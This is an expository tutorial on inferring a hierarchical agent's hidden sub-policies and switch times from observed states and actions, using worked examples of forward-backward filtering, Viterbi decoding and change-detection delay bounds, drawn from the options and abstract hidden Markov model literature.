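# Inferring when a hierarchical agent switches sub-policies from its behaviour

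## Agents that act through sub-policies, and what an observer sees

A hierarchical agent picks a routine, or sub-policy, follows it for a while, then stops and picks another. A person crossing a city, for example, decides whether to walk or take a taxi and then does so. Engineers build robots and software agents that work the same way. An observer can usually see where the agent is and what it does at each step, but not which routine it is following. The observer has to infer the routine and when the agent switches to another.

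*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the example of a taxi on a five-by-five grid with four landmarks, coloured red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one landmark and wants a ride to one of the four. The driver can move north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. The driver loses one point for each action, loses ten for a pickup or putdown in the wrong place, and gains twenty for a delivery. The job has two main routines, getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both use a shared routine for driving to a given landmark.

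In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) imagined a driver who works in the square just east of the blue landmark and knows the way there by heart. When a passenger wants to go to the blue landmark, the driver heads for work first and then goes one square west. An observer who has only a list of positions and moves can't see which of them belong to a "going to work" routine. The same list could come from a driver who chose every move separately, and it may fit several other divisions into routines.

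### States, actions and options

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At time step t the agent is in a state sₜ. For the taxi, the state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of the four landmarks, or inside the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The agent takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and gives the agent a numerical reward. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

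Every action in a plain MDP lasts one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action that last longer, which they called options. "Option" is the formal name for a sub-policy, and each one has three parts:

- an initiation set, meaning the states in which the agent may start it;
- a rule for choosing actions while it runs, π(a | s, o), which gives the probability of action a in state s under sub-policy o;
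- a termination probability, β(s, o), the chance that o stops on reaching state s.

Their example is an option for opening a door. The agent may start it where there is a door, its rule covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open. A high-level policy, μ(o | s), picks the next option once the last one has stopped. A single action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so the high-level policy of Cundy and Filan's driver can choose either "go to work" or "west".

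Sutton and colleagues illustrated the framework with a grid of four rooms. Each room has two hallways leading out of it and one option for each hallway. An option's rule takes the agent along a shortest path to its hallway. Its termination probability, β, is 0 inside the room and 1 outside, including in the hallway squares. In this example β is always 0 or 1, but it can take any value in between, so an option may also stop at unpredictable moments.

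Later work keeps the framework with small changes. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) use the same three parts but note that many methods let any option start in any state. In *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017) drop the initiation set and rely on the high-level policy to give a low probability to options that would be useless in the current state. The notation varies more. Fox and colleagues write ψ for the termination probability, while Cundy and Filan write α for it and use β for how rational the agent is.

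Agents also differ in when they reconsider. In call-and-return execution, as Klissarov and colleagues call it, the agent runs an option until it terminates. Sutton and colleagues also studied agents that interrupt themselves. At each step, such an agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing afresh, and drops the option if choosing afresh looks better. This comparison depends only on the current state and option, so to an observer the agent behaves like a call-and-return agent whose β(s, o) equals 1 wherever choosing afresh looks better. The equivalence fails if the agent is still learning, because its values, and therefore its stopping points, change during the record.

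### One time step, in order

*Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) describes the events of a single step in a fixed order. The agent arrives in state sₜ with sub-policy oₜ₋₁ from the previous step.

1. The sub-policy stops or continues. The termination indicator bₜ is 1 (stop) with probability β(sₜ, oₜ₋₁), and 0 otherwise.
2. If bₜ = 1, the agent draws a sub-policy oₜ from the high-level policy μ(· | sₜ). If bₜ = 0, it keeps the old one, so oₜ = oₜ₋₁.
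3. The agent draws an action aₜ from π(· | sₜ, oₜ).
4. The environment draws the next state sₜ₊₁ from P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

Fox and colleagues put the stopping draw at the end of a step instead of the beginning, which changes only the bookkeeping. When the taxi driver reaches work, "go to work" stops with certainty, the high-level policy selects the one-step option "west", and the taxi moves into the blue square. For that step, the observer records the work square and the action west.

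A switch is a termination after which the agent takes up a different sub-policy. Not every termination is a switch, because the high-level policy may re-select the sub-policy that has just ended. If the current sub-policy is o, the chance of a switch in state s is β(s, o) × (1 − μ(o | s)). For example, if a sub-policy stops half the time in a state where the high-level policy re-selects it 80% of the time, the chance of a switch there is 10%. Terminations followed by re-selection are very hard to detect, because the sub-policy's actions depend only on the current state and are therefore the same as if it had never stopped. (Sutton and colleagues also allow sub-policies with a time limit, and re-selecting one of these does have an effect, since it resets the clock.) Papers do not always distinguish terminations from switches. Fox and colleagues, for example, refer at one point to the choice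 made "after a switch", although their formula allows the same sub-policy to be chosen again.

### The joint probability, and the factor that cancels

Multiplying the four steps together over a record of T steps gives the probability of everything that happened, seen and unseen. Starting from a first state s₁ and an initial sub-policy o₀:

Pr(states, actions, sub-policies, terminations | s₁, o₀)
= ∏ₜ [ Pr(bₜ | sₜ, oₜ₋₁) × Pr(oₜ | bₜ, oₜ₋₁, sₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ, oₜ) ] × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

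The first product runs over all T steps and the second over the T − 1 moves between them. The stopping factor is β(sₜ, oₜ₋₁) when bₜ = 1 and 1 − β(sₜ, oₜ₋₁) when bₜ = 0. The choosing factor is μ(oₜ | sₜ) after a stop. Without a stop, it is 1 if the sub-policy stayed the same and 0 if it changed, so the sub-policy can change only after a stop.

The observer knows the states and actions and wants to compare hypotheses about the sub-policies and terminations. The first product depends on the hypothesis. The second contains only the observed states and actions, so it is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in the ratio of any two hypotheses' probabilities.

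Suppose the taxi is on a square where the routine for red goes north nine times in ten and the routine for blue goes north one time in ten, and the observer initially thinks the two routines equally likely. If the driver goes north, the odds become nine to one for red. If the road is icy and a move north succeeds only two times in three, the likelihoods under both routines are multiplied by the same 2/3, so the odds stay at nine to one. This is why Fox and colleagues can say that their inference runs "without any knowledge of the state dynamics", and why the transition probability P does not appear in the equations that Zhang and Paschalidis use to update beliefs about the current sub-policy.

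P cancels only if three conditions hold. First, the observer must see the actions. If the observer sees only positions, the calculation for each story must sum over the actions that could have produced each move, and P no longer cancels. Second, the sub-policy must affect the world only through the actions it selects. Third, the observer must already know the rules π and β. Working them out from a supposed reward requires knowing where actions lead, because an action's value depends on where it takes the agent.

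### Why the past still matters

The next action of an agent with an ordinary policy depends only on the current state, so an observer doesn't need to remember the agent's history to predict it. If the agent has sub-policies, the history generally does help, even if every rule inside them depends only on the current state.

Sutton and colleagues give the simplest example in a footnote to their paper. An agent has one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down. When its hand is halfway, the two options may call for different actions in the same state. The next action therefore depends on which option the agent is following, and that depends on what it set out to do some steps ago. They conclude that the "flat" policy, the rule from states to actions that one would write down if one ignored the options, is "unlikely to be Markov" when options last several steps. Dietterich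 makes the same point by comparing a hierarchical policy to a computer program. Both keep a stack of unfinished subroutines, so the policy's next action depends on the state together with the stack. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, describe the dependence in terms of a person's current intermediate intentions, which affect the next move and which the current state does not reveal.

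In symbols, the observer's forecast of the next action is an average over the sub-policies that might be in force:

Pr(aₜ = a | record up to sₜ) = Σₒ Pr(oₜ = o | record up to sₜ) × π(a | sₜ, o)

The second factor depends only on the current state. The first is the observer's belief about the hidden sub-policy, which depends on the whole record. Suppose an agent in one of the four rooms has chosen between the two hallways with equal probability, and it reaches a square where one option moves right and the other moves down. From the square alone, the observer can only give each move a probability of one half. But if the agent has just moved right from a square where the options disagreed in the same way, the observer can be sure it will move right again, because these options follow fixed paths and do not stop inside the room.

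This leftover memory is the observer's evidence. It is strongest where sub-policies lead to different actions and run for many steps. It disappears where the sub-policies all agree. It also disappears where every sub-policy stops after one step, because the agent then draws a new one each time and an ordinary policy could produce the same behaviour. The state and the sub-policy together form a Markov process, so the observer only needs to update the probability of each sub-policy at each step, not keep the full history.

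### Four questions

Research on hierarchical agents asks four different things of such a record, and the answers rest on different assumptions.

Policy recognition, as Bui and colleagues call it, means inferring which sub-policy an agent is currently following. Their observer already has a model of the agent's possible plans and updates its belief about the current one as observations arrive. They tried the method on people moving through a building under video surveillance. The main use is prediction, since the current sub-policy governs the next action and often many after it.

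An observer working out when the switches occurred can use evidence from later in the record. For example, the taxi driver's last step west, out of the workplace square, makes it more likely that the earlier stretch was a trip to work. During that stretch, an observer might well have thought the driver was heading straight to the blue landmark.

When the observer doesn't know the sub-policies in advance, it must infer from unlabelled behaviour how each one acts and when it stops. Zhang and Paschalidis study the basic form of this problem, in which an expert supplies one unsegmented run of states and actions. The purpose is for a learner to imitate the expert's sub-policies and then improve on them by trial and error. This is difficult because the observer knows neither the sub-policies nor the segment boundaries, and knowing either would make the other easy to find.

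An observer who overlooks the hierarchy can badly misjudge the agent's goals, which the sub-policies serve. Cundy and Filan describe someone who takes a taxi across town because taxis have served well before, and who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer who assumes that people weigh every possible course of action may explain the slower choice by concluding that the person enjoys sitting in taxis. The observer could make the same mistake about the driver who goes by way of work, and conclude that the driver likes the squares along the detour.

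Another reason to infer an agent's sub-policies is to explain a system that is already trained. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", but the forces at a robot's joints mean little to them. A trained system may also contain routines that no engineer put there. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a network only to predict an agent's actions and observations. They could then read the agent's current subgoal from the network's internal activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained for that purpose.

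## Updating the belief that a switch has happened

In the simplest version of the problem, the observer already knows the rules π, β and μ, by which the agent acts, stops and chooses again. (Learning the rules themselves is harder, and uses the calculation below as one of its steps.)

Suppose an agent on a line has two sub-policies. The right-going one moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the left-going one does the reverse. At every step, the current sub-policy stops with probability 0.1, and the agent then picks either one with equal probability. The chance of a switch at any step, h, is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An observer who initially considers the two sub-policies equally likely sees the agent move right, right, left, left, left. The agent may have switched at the third step, but the first left could also have been a stray move by the right-going sub-policy.

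### The forward recursion

The forward message, αₜ(o, b), is the probability that sub-policy o is in force at step t and that the termination indicator is b, given the states and actions through step t. Zhang and Paschalidis compute it from the previous step's message, summed over b because it no longer matters how the old sub-policy came to be in force. This sum is written αₜ₋₁(o). Each update has three parts.

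**Predict.** Before looking at the new action, the observer allows for the chance that the agent has stopped and chosen again:

- continued: (1 − β(sₜ, o)) × αₜ₋₁(o)
- stopped, then chose o: μ(o | sₜ) × Σₒ′ β(sₜ, o′) αₜ₋₁(o′)

**Weigh.** The observer multiplies each of these by π(aₜ | sₜ, o), the probability that sub-policy o would have produced the observed action.

**Normalise.** The observer divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

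Zhang and Paschalidis also allow a small chance that the agent changes sub-policy at random when the current one hasn't terminated, which makes their proofs easier. Setting that chance to zero gives the recursion above, which *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Giammarino and Paschalidis, 2021) uses for ordinary options.

In the example, the first move right takes the belief in "right-going" from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second takes it to 0.982. The third move is left. There are four possibilities for that step:

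| At step 3 | Predicted | Chance of a left | Product | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-going, continued | 0.9 × 0.9822 = 0.8840 | 0.1 | 0.0884 | 0.579 |
| Left-going, continued | 0.9 × 0.0178 = 0.0160 | 0.9 | 0.0144 | 0.094 |
| Stopped, then chose right-going | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0500 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.033 |
| Stopped, then chose left-going | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0500 | 0.9 | 0.0450 | 0.295 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.1528 | 1 |

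The belief in "right-going" is (0.0884 + 0.0050) / 0.1528 = 0.611. The probability of a termination is (0.0050 + 0.0450) / 0.1528 = 0.33, up from 0.1 before the move.

The probability of a switch is a little lower, because some of the terminations led back to the same sub-policy. To find it, we split the last two rows according to which sub-policy had been running. A change from right-going to left-going contributes 0.0450 × 0.9822 = 0.0442, and a change the other way contributes 0.0050 × 0.0178 = 0.0001. These sum to 0.0443, so the probability of a switch is 0.0443 / 0.1528 = 0.29.

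The recursion needs a starting belief, which in practice is often a guess, but a bad guess has little lasting effect. If the observer had started with a belief of 0.1 in "right-going" instead of 0.5, its belief after the fifth move would be 0.016 instead of 0.024. *Stability of the nonlinear filter for slowly switching Markov chains* (Chigansky, 2006) analyses the same two-state model. It shows that when switches are rare, the gap between two observers with different starting beliefs shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how differently the two states generate observations. For the numbers here, the limiting rate is a factor of about six per step.

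### The backward recursion and smoothing

The forward message gives the filtered estimate, which uses only the moves so far. Smoothing also uses later moves. In the example, two more lefts make it much less likely that the left at step 3 was a stray move.

The backward message, mₜ(o), is the probability of all the later moves if sub-policy o is in force at step t. It equals 1 at the last step, since nothing comes later, and the observer works back from there:

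mₜ(o) = (1 − β(sₜ₊₁, o)) × π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, o) × mₜ₊₁(o) + β(sₜ₊₁, o) × Σₒ′ μ(o′ | sₜ₊₁) × π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, o′) × mₜ₊₁(o′)

The first term covers the case where o continues, and the second covers the case where it stops. The environment's transition probabilities cancel here too, so the formula leaves them out. The message doesn't depend on bₜ, because once o is active, the future doesn't depend on whether o has just started or was already running.

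For the example, m₄ is 0.14 for right-going and 0.86 for left-going. One step further back, with a left at step 4 and another at step 5:

- m₃(right-going) = 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.052
- m₃(left-going) = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.736

The 0.95 is the probability that the same sub-policy is active at the next step, whether it continued or stopped and was chosen again. The two remaining left moves are about fourteen times as probable if the agent was already following the left-going sub-policy at step 3.

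The smoothed probability is proportional to the forward message times the backward message. Multiplying the four products in the table by the matching value of m₃ gives:

- right-going, continued: 0.0884 × 0.052 = 0.0046
- left-going, continued: 0.0144 × 0.736 = 0.0106
- stopped, then chose right-going: 0.0050 × 0.052 = 0.0003
- stopped, then chose left-going: 0.0450 × 0.736 = 0.0331

These add up to 0.0486. The probability of "right-going" at step 3 falls to (0.0046 + 0.0003) / 0.0486 = 0.10. The probability of a termination rises to (0.0003 + 0.0331) / 0.0486 = 0.69, and the same split as before puts the probability of a switch at 0.67. Over the whole record:

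| Step | Move | Right-going, filtered | Right-going, smoothed | Switch at this step, filtered | Switch at this step, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | right | 0.982 | 0.770 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | left | 0.611 | 0.100 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 4 | left | 0.143 | 0.026 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 | left | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At the last step the two estimates agree, since there is no later evidence. Smoothing also lowers the belief in "right-going" at steps 1 and 2, because the three lefts at the end make it more plausible that the agent was left-going all along and began with two stray moves.

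The filtered probability of a switch never gets above 0.29. An observer who reported a switch only when the probability that it had just happened was above one half would never report one, although by step 4 they would be fairly sure that the agent was going left. This is because the evidence for the switch arrives after the switch has happened. Waiting a step or two therefore helps a great deal. The fourth move raises the probability of a switch at step 3 from 0.29 to 0.59, and the fifth raises it to 0.67. Even an endless run of further lefts would raise it only to about 0.68, because the observer can tell from later moves that the agent is now going left, but not exactly which of the early moves were strays.

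The backward message is easy to get wrong. Zhang and Paschalidis found that an earlier version of the algorithm ignored how future states depend on the current sub-policy. The sub-policy chooses the actions that lead to those states, and most of the evidence that smoothing adds comes through this dependence.

### The single most probable sequence

Smoothing gives a probability for each step separately. An observer may instead want a single sequence for the whole record that states which sub-policy was running at each step and whether it terminated there. Choosing the most likely sub-policy at each step doesn't always produce a possible sequence, because it can place a change of sub-policy where β is zero and the current sub-policy could not have terminated.

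The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable complete sequence of sub-policies. It works like the forward recursion, but takes the largest of the incoming terms instead of adding them. For each sub-policy at each step, it stores the probability of the most probable sequence ending there and a pointer to the previous sub-policy in that sequence. At the end of the record, the observer picks the final sub-policy with the highest stored probability and follows the pointers back.

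In the example, the left move at step 3 could be a stray move or the result of a switch. If the right-going sub-policy continues and makes a stray left move, the step contributes a factor of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it stops and the agent picks the left-going sub-policy, which then moves left, the factor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. After three moves, the best sequence is therefore still right-going throughout, and it is twice as probable as one that switches at step 3. The fourth move reverses this. Two stray moves in a row contribute 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, whereas a switch followed by an ordinary left move contributes 0.045 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.036. Tracing the pointers back from step 4 now gives a switch at step 3, where the best sequence previously had a stray move. The fifth move doesn't change this.

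This best sequence, whose only termination is at step 3, has a probability of 56%. Including sequences with the same sub-policies but extra terminations brings the total for "right, right, left, left, left" to 66%. The runner-up is left-going throughout and has a probability of 16%. Reporting only the best sequence hides how close the alternatives are, and on longer records even the best sequence can have a tiny probability.

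The Viterbi path also tends to leave out terminations after which the agent re-selects the same sub-policy. When a sub-policy is in force on both sides of a step, the path includes a termination there only if stopping and re-selecting it, β(s, o) × μ(o | s), is more probable than continuing, 1 − β(s, o). In the example, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9. Counting terminations along the path therefore in effect counts switches.

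### What each calculation costs

With K sub-policies and T steps, there are Kᵀ possible sequences of sub-policies. Two sub-policies and five steps give only 32, which could all be listed, but a record of realistic length has too many. The recursions avoid listing them because the next step depends on the past only through the current sub-policy.

A full forward update goes from every pair of sub-policy and termination indicator to every such pair. That takes 4K² terms per step, so the computation for the whole record grows as K²T. With options, the choice of the next sub-policy after a termination doesn't depend on the old one, so the observer can add up the probability of all terminations once and share it out according to μ. The computation then grows only as KT. The same saving applies to the backward recursion, where the sum over next sub-policies is the same for every old one, and to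 the Viterbi algorithm, where the best sequence that ends in a termination is the same whatever comes next.

The methods differ more in memory than in running time. Filtering stores only the K current probabilities, so it can run indefinitely. Smoothing must store each step's forward message until the backward pass reaches it, about KT numbers in total, and the Viterbi algorithm must store a similar number of pointers. Smoothing the whole record also can't begin until the record ends. Giammarino and Paschalidis point out that this becomes resource-intensive in learning, where each round of refitting needs another sweep through all the data. Their online method updates a running summary with each state-action pair as it arrives, then discards the pair.

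In the forward pass, the probability of the entire record shrinks towards zero as the record grows, and a computer eventually rounds it to zero. Normalising at every step prevents this. The product of the totals divided out at each step is the probability of the record under the assumed rules. For the five moves here, that is 0.5 × 0.788 × 0.153 × 0.420 × 0.757 = 0.019.

### Detection delay

Filtered beliefs lag behind switches, and the size of the lag is easiest to see in log-odds. Let L be the logarithm of the odds in favour of "right-going". Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, wrote the two-alternative filter in this form to study how people judge a source that changes without warning. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) has the same update in a compact version:

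Lₜ = log[ π(aₜ | right-going) / π(aₜ | left-going) ] + log[ ((1 − h) e^L + h) / (h e^L + 1 − h) ], where L on the right-hand side is the value from step t − 1.

The first term is the evidence from the new move, which in the example is log 9 = 2.20 for a move right and −2.20 for a move left. The second term is the old belief, discounted for the chance of a switch. This term can't exceed log((1 − h)/h), which is log 19 = 2.94 in the example, however strong the old belief is.

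That ceiling keeps the delay short. After the first two moves L is 4.01, which the discount cuts to 2.65. The first left lowers it to 0.45, so "right-going" is still more likely. The discount then cuts it to 0.41, and the second left lowers it to −1.79. A longer run of rights would have changed little. After a thousand of them, the belief in "right-going" would be 0.993, and one left would cut it to 0.65 and a second to 0.16. An observer who thought switches impossible would not discount the evidence, and after the same thousand rights would need a thousand lefts to return to even odds.

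After a switch, the moves don't all point the right way. The average evidence per step in favour of the new sub-policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, between the two action distributions, as *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) notes:

D = Σₐ π(a | new) × log[ π(a | new) / π(a | old) ] = 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 = 1.76 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The observer has to overcome a carried-over belief of about log(1/h) and gains D per step, so the delay is roughly log(1/h)/D. In the example, the delay is 3.00 / 1.76 = 1.7, or about two steps.

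A limit theorem from Khasminskii and Zeitouni (1996), *Asymptotic filtering for finite state Markov chains*, supports the estimate. It gives the error of the best possible filter for a hidden state observed through independent noise. Chigansky (2005), in *On filtering of Markov chains in strong noise*, restates the result for rare switches. With two symmetric states, it implies that the filter is wrong on about a fraction h log(1/h)/D of steps. Since switches occur on a fraction h of steps, this is about log(1/h)/D wrong steps per switch. The theorem describes the limit as h goes to zero, so at h = 0.05 the formula is only a guide.

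Rare switches are therefore harder to detect from the same number of steps. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019) reports that when the environment changes less often, the ideal observer recovers more slowly after a change but eventually becomes more accurate, because it can use evidence from a longer period.

### False alarms

The delay formula above is for an observer who always names the likelier sub-policy. Someone who has to act on a switch, by stopping a machine for instance, may want more certainty and accept a longer wait. The theory of quickest change detection deals with this trade-off. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out its Bayesian form, which is due to Shiryaev. The observer updates the probability that a change has already happened, by the same predict, weigh and normalise steps,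 and raises an alarm once that probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 − ε, the probability of a false alarm is at most ε. (They write α for this limit, which here would clash with the forward message.) The average delay is then approximately

|log ε| / (D + |log(1 − h)|)

and no other procedure with the same limit on false alarms does better as ε becomes small. The result rests on these conditions:

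- There is one change, and it is permanent.
- The observations are independent, with one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it.
- The change has the same known probability h of arriving at each step.
- The divergence between the two distributions is positive and finite in both directions.
- The tolerated false-alarm probability ε tends to zero.

With ε = 0.05 and the example's other numbers, the formula gives 1.7 steps, almost the same as log(1/h)/D, because ε and h happen to be equal. With ε = 0.001, it gives 3.8 steps. In the five-move record, the belief in "left-going" first passes 0.95 at step 5, two steps after the first left move.

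At realistic values of ε, the approximation can be quite inaccurate. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated readings whose average jumps from 0 to 1, with h = 0.01. At a false-alarm probability of about 0.0056, the test took 13.9 steps on average, while a more refined version of the formula predicted 16.6. At a probability of about 0.12, the test took 6.9 steps, while the refined formula predicted 10.3.

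An agent with sub-policies breaks two of the conditions. Its moves depend on the state, so they are not identically distributed. *General asymptotic Bayesian theory of quickest change detection* (Tartakovskii and Veeravalli, 2004) extends the result to such cases. It replaces D with the long-run average of the evidence per step, and requires this average to converge fast enough. For a taxi, the average would be higher when more of its steps fall on squares where the routines differ.

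The more serious difference is that the agent can switch back. Because of the ceiling on the carried-over belief, the filter in the example can never be more than 99.3% sure of the current sub-policy. An alarm set at 99.9% would never sound, however long the agent kept going left. Shiryaev's test can reach any threshold below 1 because it assumes the change is permanent, so its belief in the change doesn't fall between observations. An observer who needs that much certainty about a switching agent has to estimate something else, such as the probability that the agent has switched at least once since some earlier step.

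### When both sub-policies prescribe the same action

Suppose that after the second move the agent enters a corridor in which both sub-policies go right with probability 0.9. The weighing step then multiplies every possibility by the same number, which normalising cancels, so only the prediction step changes the belief. The belief in "right-going" falls from 0.982 to 0.934, 0.891 and then 0.852, moving a tenth of the way to one half at each step. The observer grows less certain because these moves don't show which sub-policy is active, and the agent might have switched unseen.

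If the agent leaves the corridor and then goes steadily left, smoothing can show that a switch probably happened inside the corridor, but not where. With a constant termination probability, the switch is equally likely to have happened at any step in the corridor.

D in the delay formula is zero in such a place. Under Shiryaev's assumption of a single change, the observer can only wait until enough time has passed to make the change probable. With ε and h both at 0.05, that takes about 58 steps. Small differences also make detection slow. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a series of noisy readings whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 while their standard deviation stays at 1, which makes D only 0.005. The change can't be seen by eye, and the test takes about 500 readings to detect it.

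### When termination depends on the state

So far, the agent could end a sub-policy anywhere. If it can do so only in particular places, as in the four-room grid, the recursions stay the same, but the inferred time of a switch can change a lot.

Suppose instead that the agent makes the same five moves, but from step 2 onwards it can end its sub-policy only on the square it reaches at step 4, where it does so with probability 0.4. The expected number of terminations over steps 2 to 5 is the same as before. The filtered belief in "right-going" is now 0.900, 0.988, 0.900, 0.240 and 0.034. The left move at step 3 lowers the belief only slightly, because the agent had no opportunity to switch. With smoothing, the probability of a switch is zero at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. The inferred switch is therefore one step later than before, and the first left move was probably a stray.

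An observer can be certain that a sub-policy has ended without seeing an action that reveals it. When the taxi driver reaches work, the prediction step redistributes all the probability on "go to work" according to the high-level policy, before the observer sees the next move.

### When the assumed termination rate is wrong

An observer who knows how the sub-policies act may still have the wrong idea of how often they stop. For the same five moves, these are the filtered probabilities of "right-going" under four assumed rates, of which 0.1 is the true one:

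| Assumed termination probability | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.401 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.982 | 0.611 | 0.143 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.955 | 0.229 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The observer in the last row changes its mind at the first left. Most of its changes of mind would be false alarms, even though this one looks like an advantage on this record. The right-going sub-policy makes a stray left once in ten moves, while real switches come once in twenty. The same problem arises with any assumed termination probability of 0.2 or more, because the assumed chance of a switch is then at least as high as the chance of a stray move, and a single contrary move can overturn any belief.

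An observer that assumes too low a switch rate makes the opposite error and detects switches late. After a long run of rights, the observer in the second row needs three lefts instead of two to conclude that the agent has switched. A tenfold error in the rate adds only one action to the delay because the delay depends on h only through its logarithm. If the observer assumes a rate of exactly zero, however, the delay grows with the length of the run.

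Barendregt, Josić and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations*, found the same pattern in a continuous-time model of an observer judging which way a field of dots is drifting. Overestimating the rate of change made the observer's judgment vulnerable to noise, and underestimating it slowed the recovery after a change. A wrong rate mattered most in tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the observer gains about five nats of evidence between changes. In very hard tasks the observer does badly whatever rate it assumes, and in very easy ones the evidence soon corrects any mistake. The two-direction example provides about 35 nats between switches (1.76 a step for twenty steps), so by this measure a wrong rate does fairly little harm there.

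People seem to adjust their assumed rate to the situation, though not perfectly. Glaze and colleagues asked people to judge which of two sources had produced each of a series of points. Across blocks, they varied the chance of a source change between 0.05 and 0.95 without telling people. The rates that best explained people's answers correlated with the true rates at 0.72. When switches are rare enough, an observer may not need to know the rate. Khasminskii and Zeitouni constructed simple filters that do not use it and still approach the smallest possible error as switches become rarer.

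## Hierarchies of several levels and noisy observations

The recursions above assume a single layer of sub-policies and an observer who sees every state and action correctly. Neither assumption holds when a surveillance camera tracks a person leaving a building by the east exit. The person has plans for the building, the current wing and the current room, and the camera gives only a rough position. Bui and colleagues addressed both problems with the Abstract Hidden Markov Model, which treats plan recognition as inference about a hierarchy of policies.

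Their observer sees noisy positions but not actions. The environment's transition probabilities therefore don't cancel, and the observer has to know them as well as the policies' rules. The model contains no reward, so the observer can track people whether or not they act sensibly.

### The stack of policies

The paper's main example is a building with eight rooms, each a five-by-five grid, divided into a north and a south wing. It has an entrance on each of its four sides, and a door in the centre joins the wings. An agent's behaviour has three levels above the single move:

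- at level 1, each room has four policies, one for leaving by each door;
- at level 2, each wing has three policies, one for each way out of the wing;
- at level 3, the building has four policies, one for each exit.

A policy at level k can stop only if the policy below it has just stopped. With oᵏ for the policy at level k and bₜᵏ for its termination indicator, the rule is:

Pr(bₜᵏ = 1) = β(sₜ, oᵏ) if bₜᵏ⁻¹ = 1, and 0 otherwise

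A single move always stops after one step, and the top-level policy stays in force for the whole record. The terminations at any step therefore run from the bottom of the stack up to some level and end there. Bui and colleagues call this level the highest level of termination, written ℓₜ here. It fixes the status of every policy, since everything up to ℓₜ has stopped and everything above it continues. In the building it takes three values:

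| The agent has just moved to | ℓₜ | What the agent chooses again |
|---|---|---|
| another square in the same room | 0 | the move |
| another room in the same wing | 1 | the room policy and the move |
| the other wing | 2 | the wing policy, the room policy and the move |

After a termination, the agent refills the stack from the top down. The policy at level ℓₜ + 1, which is still running, picks the new policy below it with probability μ(oᵏ | sₜ, oᵏ⁺¹). The new policy picks the next one down in the same way, until the lowest policy picks an action. With one layer of sub-policies under a fixed top-level policy, these two rules reduce to the two-level model of the previous section.

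A policy can stop because it has reached its goal or because it has failed, for instance when the agent leaves a room by the wrong door. The model treats both as ordinary terminations. Because the model also includes the agent's location, an observer can still tell whether the agent is retrying the old goal or has moved on to the next one.

### Why the belief grows, and when it stays small

To infer the whole stack, an observer needs a probability for every combination of policies. In this section, K is the number of levels. If each level has n candidate policies, there are nᴷ combinations. For an agent on a known square of the building, there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations. For all 200 squares there are 9,600, which a computer can handle exactly. But with ten levels and four candidates at each, there are more than a million combinations for a single square.

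The numbers would be much smaller if the observer could treat each level separately, given the one next to it. Bui and colleagues proved that this works when the observer knows the policy at level k and the state and time at which it started. The policies above it are then independent of the policies below it and of the current state, because a higher policy affects the lower ones only by choosing the policy in between. Once that policy has started in a known state at a known time, the higher policies don't affect how it runs.

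All three pieces of knowledge matter. Suppose the observer knows that the agent is following the wing policy "go to the centre door", but not where that policy started. Agents bound for one building exit may usually start it in one room, and agents bound for another exit in a different room. The agent's current square then still carries information about which exit it is heading for.

If the observer knows the states and all the starting and stopping times, the belief about the stack becomes a chain. It consists of a probability for each top-level policy and a table linking each level to the one below. For the ten-level example, the chain takes 4 + 9 × 16 = 148 numbers instead of about a million.

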